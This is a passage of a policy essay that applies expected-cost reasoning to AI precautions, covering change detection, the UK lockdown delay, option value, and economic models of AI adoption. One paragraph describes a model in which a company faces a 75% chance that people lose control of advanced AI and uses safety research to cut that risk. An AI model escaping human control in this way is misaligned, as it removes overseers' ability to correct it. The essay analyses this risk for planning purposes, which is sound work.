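The last column adds up to 18.4, so waiting is slightly worse than acting now. If e fell only to 50%, the cost in the first row would be 60, the total would be 15.2, and waiting would be clearly better. Waiting and acting now break even when the late precaution still averts 32.5% of the loss. With e at 30%, waiting would also be better if the test were right more than about 83% of the time.

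Now let p be 10%. Acting at once costs 10 + 0.1 × 0.4 × 100 = 14, and never acting costs 10. A warning from the test would raise the probability to 31% (0.08 / 0.26), but a precaution that averts only 30% of the loss isn't worth taking unless the probability is above 33%. The government shouldn't act even after a warning, so the test has no value and never acting is the best choice.

| Probability of the forecast | Act now | Wait, e falls to 30% | Wait, e falls to 50% | Never act |
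|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18 | 18.4 | 15.2 | 20 |
| 10% | 14 | 10.2 | 8.6 | 10 |

Someone who puts the probability at 20% and someone who puts it at 10% disagree about whether to act now, but both get their lowest cost by waiting if the precaution will still work well later. Both should therefore be willing to pay something now to keep e at 50%, for example by drafting a law, training inspectors or buying supplies. Doing so is worth up to 2.8 at 20% (18 − 15.2) and up to 1.4 at 10% (10 − 8.6). The same reasoning supports making a vaccine but postponing the injections, as the US government could have done in 1976.

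### How many false alarms does an early warning cost?

Officials following the evidence about AI usually have to decide when a monthly figure has changed, rather than judge the result of a single test. Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection, and *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) traces it to factory quality control in the 1920s and 1930s.

One classic method, CuSum, keeps a running total W. Each month it adds the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which here compares a change with no change:

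new W = max(0, old W + ln(likelihood ratio))

Ordinary months pull the total down towards zero, and months that resemble the predicted change push it up. Officials raise the alarm when the total passes a chosen threshold. With a higher threshold, they get fewer false alarms but notice real changes later.

Suppose AI shifts the average of some monthly measure, such as unemployment among young programmers. The table uses a standard approximation to give a rough average of how long CuSum takes to detect the shift. Shifts are in standard deviations, a measure of how much the figure normally varies from month to month.

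| Size of the shift | One false alarm every ten years | One false alarm every two years |
|---|---|---|
| Half a standard deviation | 16 months | 7 months |
| One standard deviation | 6 months | 4 months |

Accepting five times as many false alarms cuts the delay in the first row by more than half. Halving the noise in the data, as in the second row, cuts it slightly more without adding false alarms. Governments can therefore often do better by improving their statistics than by acting on weaker evidence.

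If officials can say in advance how likely the change is to begin in any given month, they can calculate the probability that it has already begun. Under fairly simple assumptions, the best method is to raise the alarm when that probability passes a fixed level. The rule for acting on a forecast has the same form.

These methods usually assume that each extra month of delay does the same harm. Halme and Koivunen also describe a version by the engineer H. Vincent Poor for harm that grows exponentially. If each month's delay does β times as much harm as the month before, officials add ln β to the running total every month. For harm that doubles every four months, that is 0.17. When nothing has changed, the monthly data lower the total by an average of 0.5 if the expected shift is one standard deviation, but by only 0.125 if it is half of one. In the second, noisier case, the total would therefore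 drift upwards and eventually trigger an alarm even without a change. When harm grows that much faster than evidence accumulates, monitoring is little help, and the government has to decide based on the forecast.

### What a week cost in March 2020

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published a rare official estimate of the harm caused by acting late. Its *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* concludes that the national lockdown of 23 March 2020 should have come a week earlier. According to modelling, England alone would then have had about 23,000 fewer deaths by 1 July. The inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, put the reduction at 48% in her statement on the *Module 2 Report*.

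These figures imply about 48,000 deaths with the delay and 25,000 without it, so waiting one week nearly doubled the number of deaths. If a second week had multiplied deaths by the same factor, it would have added about 44,000 more. Under exponential growth, each week of delay does more harm than the last.

Delay also made the response more burdensome. Ministers introduced advisory restrictions on 16 March, and the inquiry thinks that acting sooner might have made the compulsory lockdown shorter or even unnecessary. In terms of the rule, waiting raised C as well as lowering e. Officials didn't see how late they were, because there was too little testing. By 13 March it was clear that the true number of cases was several times their estimate.

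People who want early action on AI can fairly conclude from this that a government with poor data may already be late when it first sees a problem. The comparison is otherwise weak. By mid-March 2020 the virus was spreading through Britain, so p was close to 1, whereas disagreements about AI are mainly about p. The number of people infected was also doubling, and that number is close to the harm itself. AI systems' time horizons can double several times without anyone being hurt, and then the systems can do a lot of damage once they are able to get past common defences.

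The British inquiry also studied a threat that turned out to be real, unlike the swine flu of 1976. Judging decisions by their results can make good decisions look bad and bad ones look good, and the inquiry avoids this mistake at least once. It says the four UK governments took a risk in the second half of 2021, and that the consequences would have been disastrous if the vaccines had worked less well or Omicron had been as severe as earlier variants.

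The most important difference is that staying at home reduces infections by itself, whereas developing AI more slowly reduces the danger only if somebody uses the extra time well. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a company that divides its computing power among customers, research on more capable AI, and safety research. In his scenario, which uses the AI Futures Project's judgements, it takes 18 months at full speed to get from AI that automates coding to AI that dominates the top human experts, with a 75% chance that people lose control along the way.

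Gan then caps the risk at about 1% a month. Without protection, the final system's risk would be about 57 times that limit, so safety research would have to halve it almost six times. At the assumed rate of one halving every 2.9 months, this would take about 17 months if all computing power went to safety research. The company has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 it can lose before a rival catches up. If safety research were only half as productive as assumed, the work would take 34 months, and no plan could meet both the risk limit and the 30-month deadline.

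Gan's main plan is for the company to do safety research first and develop new systems afterwards. If safety research is just productive enough for this plan, the risk falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. But a pause in which the company only serves its customers would produce no new protection, and the existing systems would stay dangerous throughout. Gan stresses that nobody has measured how productive safety research is. So for a pause, e could be large or close to zero, and supporters of a pause have to explain what researchers would achieve during it.

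### Harms that are hard to count

In their report for RAND, Sarma and colleagues describe the consequences of both mistakes. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments aren't ready, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards, AI may fail where failure would do the most harm, and countries with better plans may get ahead. If it doesn't arrive until 2050, a government that prepared in the 2020s will have paid early for technical staff and testing facilities it can still use.

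That seems to favor acting early, but doing so can cause harm that is easy to overlook. Sarma and colleagues point out that complying with rules is easier for large companies than for start-ups, and that barriers to open-source development could leave a few companies with most of the power. Badly written limits could weaken the AI tools that defenders use. Rules may also discourage research, and nobody can count the innovations people never pursued. These losses are spread over many people and years, while a disaster is vivid and people can see who failed to prevent it. Officials who want to avoid blame will therefore tend to give the losses too little weight.

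The benefits of a precaution are also hard to measure, because nobody can count the disasters it prevented. A government can still calculate how large the hidden costs would have to be to change its decision. In the first example, with p at 20%, acting is right as long as the total cost stays below 12 (0.2 × 0.6 × 100). The visible cost is 10, so hidden costs above 2 would reverse the decision. A strict licensing law could easily have hidden costs a fifth as large as its visible ones, but a programme to train government testers probably wouldn't.

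### Which choice is harder to undo?

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) gives an economic reason for delaying some choices, using the example of whether to develop wild land. A developer who waits can still build later, but nobody can restore the wilderness once it has been developed. If people will soon know more about what the wilderness is worth, waiting has an extra value, which economists call quasi-option value.

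A company deciding whether to publish a model's weights faces a similar choice. Suppose publication brings benefits of 5 a year for two years, with a 10% chance of causing harm worth 80. Publishing now has an expected value of 10 − 0.1 × 80 = 2, so it is better than never publishing. But suppose researchers will know for certain within a year whether the model is dangerous. If the company waits and publishes only if the model is safe, it loses the first year's benefits, but the expected value is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so waiting is better than publishing now.

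Regulation can be hard to undo as well. The OECD points out that the costs of a policy may be as irreversible as the damage it prevents. A licensing law may create an agency and a group of protected companies that resist repeal, and engineers who leave the country may not come back. The same theory can therefore support delaying a release or delaying a law, depending on which would be harder to reverse. Politicians can make a law easier to reverse by giving it an expiry date, which weakens the case for delaying it.

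The first example shows what it is worth to be able to stop. Suppose the precaution costs 5 now and another 5 after six months, when the result of the 80% test arrives. The government continues after a warning and stops after an all-clear, losing all protection if it stops. The expected cost is:

5 + 0.32 × 5 + 0.16 × 40 + 0.04 × 100 = 17

The cost of paying in two stages includes the first payment, the second payment after a warning, the remaining loss if the warning was right, and the full loss if the all-clear was wrong. The total is less than the 18 it costs to commit the whole amount at once.

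Companies can use the same idea when they adopt AI. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) compares full deployment, a small pilot and waiting. In a pilot, a firm learns how AI works in its own organisation, which it can't learn by watching others, and it can still abandon the project. According to the paper, though, splitting a decision into steps helps only if the firm can actually stop and its losses are limited. For example, if politics would prevent a government from ever cancelling a trial, starting the trial commits it to the full programme.

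Whether to act early or wait depends as much on how fast people learn as on what they can undo. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) reaches this conclusion for climate policy. Waiting can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but early action is better if they learn slowly and the climate may soon pass a tipping point. The evidence about AI fits neither case neatly, because researchers can test a new model within weeks but a laboratory trial on biological weapons takes much longer.

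### Learning while a risky technology spreads

The calculation about publishing weights assumed that researchers would learn about the danger whether or not the company published. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this "independent learning" and notes that Arrow and Fisher's result depends on it. If the only way to learn were to publish, the company would know no more after a year of waiting, and the second year alone would have a negative expected value (5 − 8 = −3), so publishing at once, with a value of 2, would be better than waiting. Economic models of AI reach different conclusions about speed largely because of this assumption.

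Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume independent learning. In their model, every sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one whose quality grows faster. The new technology may also turn out to cause a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that adopted it can't switch back. As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming. A sector should adopt the new technology when:

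this year's gain > chance of disaster this year × chance of being unable to switch back × lasting loss

In one example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. If it is, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using the new technology cannot abandon it. Output grows by 2% a year with the old technology and 2.6% with the new one. One sector would suffer yearly damage of three times its output. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that one is coming has fallen to 8.4%. Switching to the new technology would then raise the sector's output by 13%, but the expected loss is 44% of a year's output, so the sector should wait. It should switch after about 35 years, and the whole economy takes about 40 years to switch.

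If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year instead, it is best to adopt it more slowly, over almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons for this. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, and when its benefits grow quickly, a short delay loses little of their total value. The result holds only if the damage exceeds what the technology produces. If the damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

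The 60-year delay shouldn't guide AI policy, and Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution in interpreting their conclusions. Their model discounts the future at 4% a year, so if the technology grows by 3.8% a year, a permanent loss counts as 500 times the first year's loss (1 / 0.002). At 2.6% growth, it counts as only 71 times. Much of the delay comes from how close the 3.8% growth rate is to the discount rate. The model also requires growth to stay below the discount rate, so it can't represent the fastest forecasts, such as an economy growing by 30% a year. Its more durable lesson is that society should start with the uses that would do the least damage. Companies won't necessarily do this, since they bear only part of the damage.

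Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, reaches the opposite conclusion by assuming that regulators learn about harms from real use. Faster adoption then reveals problems sooner, and this argument is stronger if people can reverse the adoption. It works for a chatbot that gives bad tax advice, because users will notice the errors and the company can correct them, but not for an AI that helps people make biological weapons, where the first clear evidence from real use might be an epidemic.

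A limited trial can provide some of this learning without the full risk. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator first decide whether an AI system needs a restricted trial before release. If it does, the regulator uses the results to allow the release or withdraw the system. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning both from use and from the passage of time. They find that a regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee by capping how fast a company can expand a technology and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. A company with private reasons to worry can still expand more slowly.

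Under the assumptions of Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, this cap is also the only such policy that the regulator never has a reason to abandon later. That is attractive given that Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. But the model has only one regulator and one company. With several companies in several countries, a regulator might well abandon the cap if a foreign rival ignored it.

### Can a large enough loss justify anything?

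The threshold C / (eL) shrinks towards zero as L grows. If the loss in the first example were a million instead of 100, the government should act on a forecast with a probability of one in 60,000. Sarma and colleagues object that the claim that the costs are lopsided, taken to extremes, can justify almost any level of spending on precautions.

One reply is that an extreme loss can occur on both sides. Suppose a pause makes it less likely that companies lose control of AI, but more likely that a dictatorship gets powerful AI first, and that both outcomes would be equally terrible. If the pause lowers the first probability by a and raises the second by b, the government should pause when:

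(a − b)L > C

When the possible loss is enormous, the cost of a pause hardly matters, and the decision depends on whether the pause lowers the chance of that loss more than it raises it. If a pause lowers the chance by two percentage points in some ways but raises it by three in others, it does harm, and the harm grows with the size of the loss. People proposing a precaution therefore still need to show that it works when the possible loss is extreme, because a mistake about its effects does more harm in that case.

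A government also has to choose between precautions, because money spent on one remote catastrophe can't be spent on pandemics or earthquakes. It should compare how much expected loss each precaution averts for its cost (peL / C) and fund those with the highest ratio first. This keeps a single frightening scenario from taking the whole budget, though one with a large enough L will still rank first unless someone checks the estimates of p and e.

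A useful check is to apply the rule only to losses that people can already document, leaving out the extreme loss. Repairing hospital computers passes because criminals already attack them. A worldwide pause probably fails, so its supporters have to defend their estimates of p and e directly. They may still be right, since the worst disasters may have no precedent, but people should know when a policy depends entirely on such estimates.

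Sarma and colleagues compare planning for AI with planning for a war over Taiwan, which defence officials do without agreeing on how likely the war is. Those officials write plans and buy equipment, but they don't act as if the war had begun, so the comparison supports only similar preparations for AI. Acting too late is clearly worse than acting too early when the measures are inexpensive, but nobody has shown that this is also true of expensive restrictions.

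### Which measures should come first?

Some precautions are useful even if the forecast is wrong. If a measure brings benefits worth B in either case, its threshold becomes:

p > (C − B) / (eL)

If C is 10, B is 8 and the other numbers stay the same, the threshold falls from 17% to about 3%. If B is larger than C, the government should act whatever it thinks of the forecast. The table ranks measures by this value, how easy they are to undo, and their lead time. The order and most of the lead times are rough judgements.

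| Measure | Can people undo it? | Lead time | Value if the forecast is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing weak software in hospitals and utilities | They would have no reason to | Months to years | High, since attacks already happen |
| Government testers, attack counts and measures of AI research speed | Easily | About a year | High, since they help to show that it is wrong |
| Unemployment benefits that start at a trigger | Easily, until payments begin | Years | Moderate, since they help in any recession |
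| Better protection of model weights | Fairly easily | Months to years | Moderate, since companies lose less to ordinary theft |
| Releasing the most capable models in stages | Easily | Weeks | Low, and some users wait longer |
| Pausing one company's training for some weeks | Easily | Days to weeks | Low, and the company loses time |
| Licences to build models | With difficulty, once companies benefit from them | A year or two | Probably negative |
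| An international pause lasting years | With difficulty | Years | Strongly negative |

A long lead time is a reason to start a measure early if it is cheap or reversible. If the measure is expensive, a long lead time is a reason to prepare for it before deciding whether to adopt it. For instance, governments could develop ways to check whether other countries have stopped training large models before deciding whether to agree to a pause. This would keep e from falling while they wait.

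The date of the disruption can change the order of the measures in the table. If it were a year away, benefits that take three years to set up would not prevent any of the first losses, though they might help later. The main options left would be staged releases, short pauses and security improvements that companies could make within months. People who expect disruption that soon therefore have a reason to support measures near the bottom of the table. A government that doubts their forecast can still take the quick steps that are easy to reverse, and set a date for deciding whether to continue.
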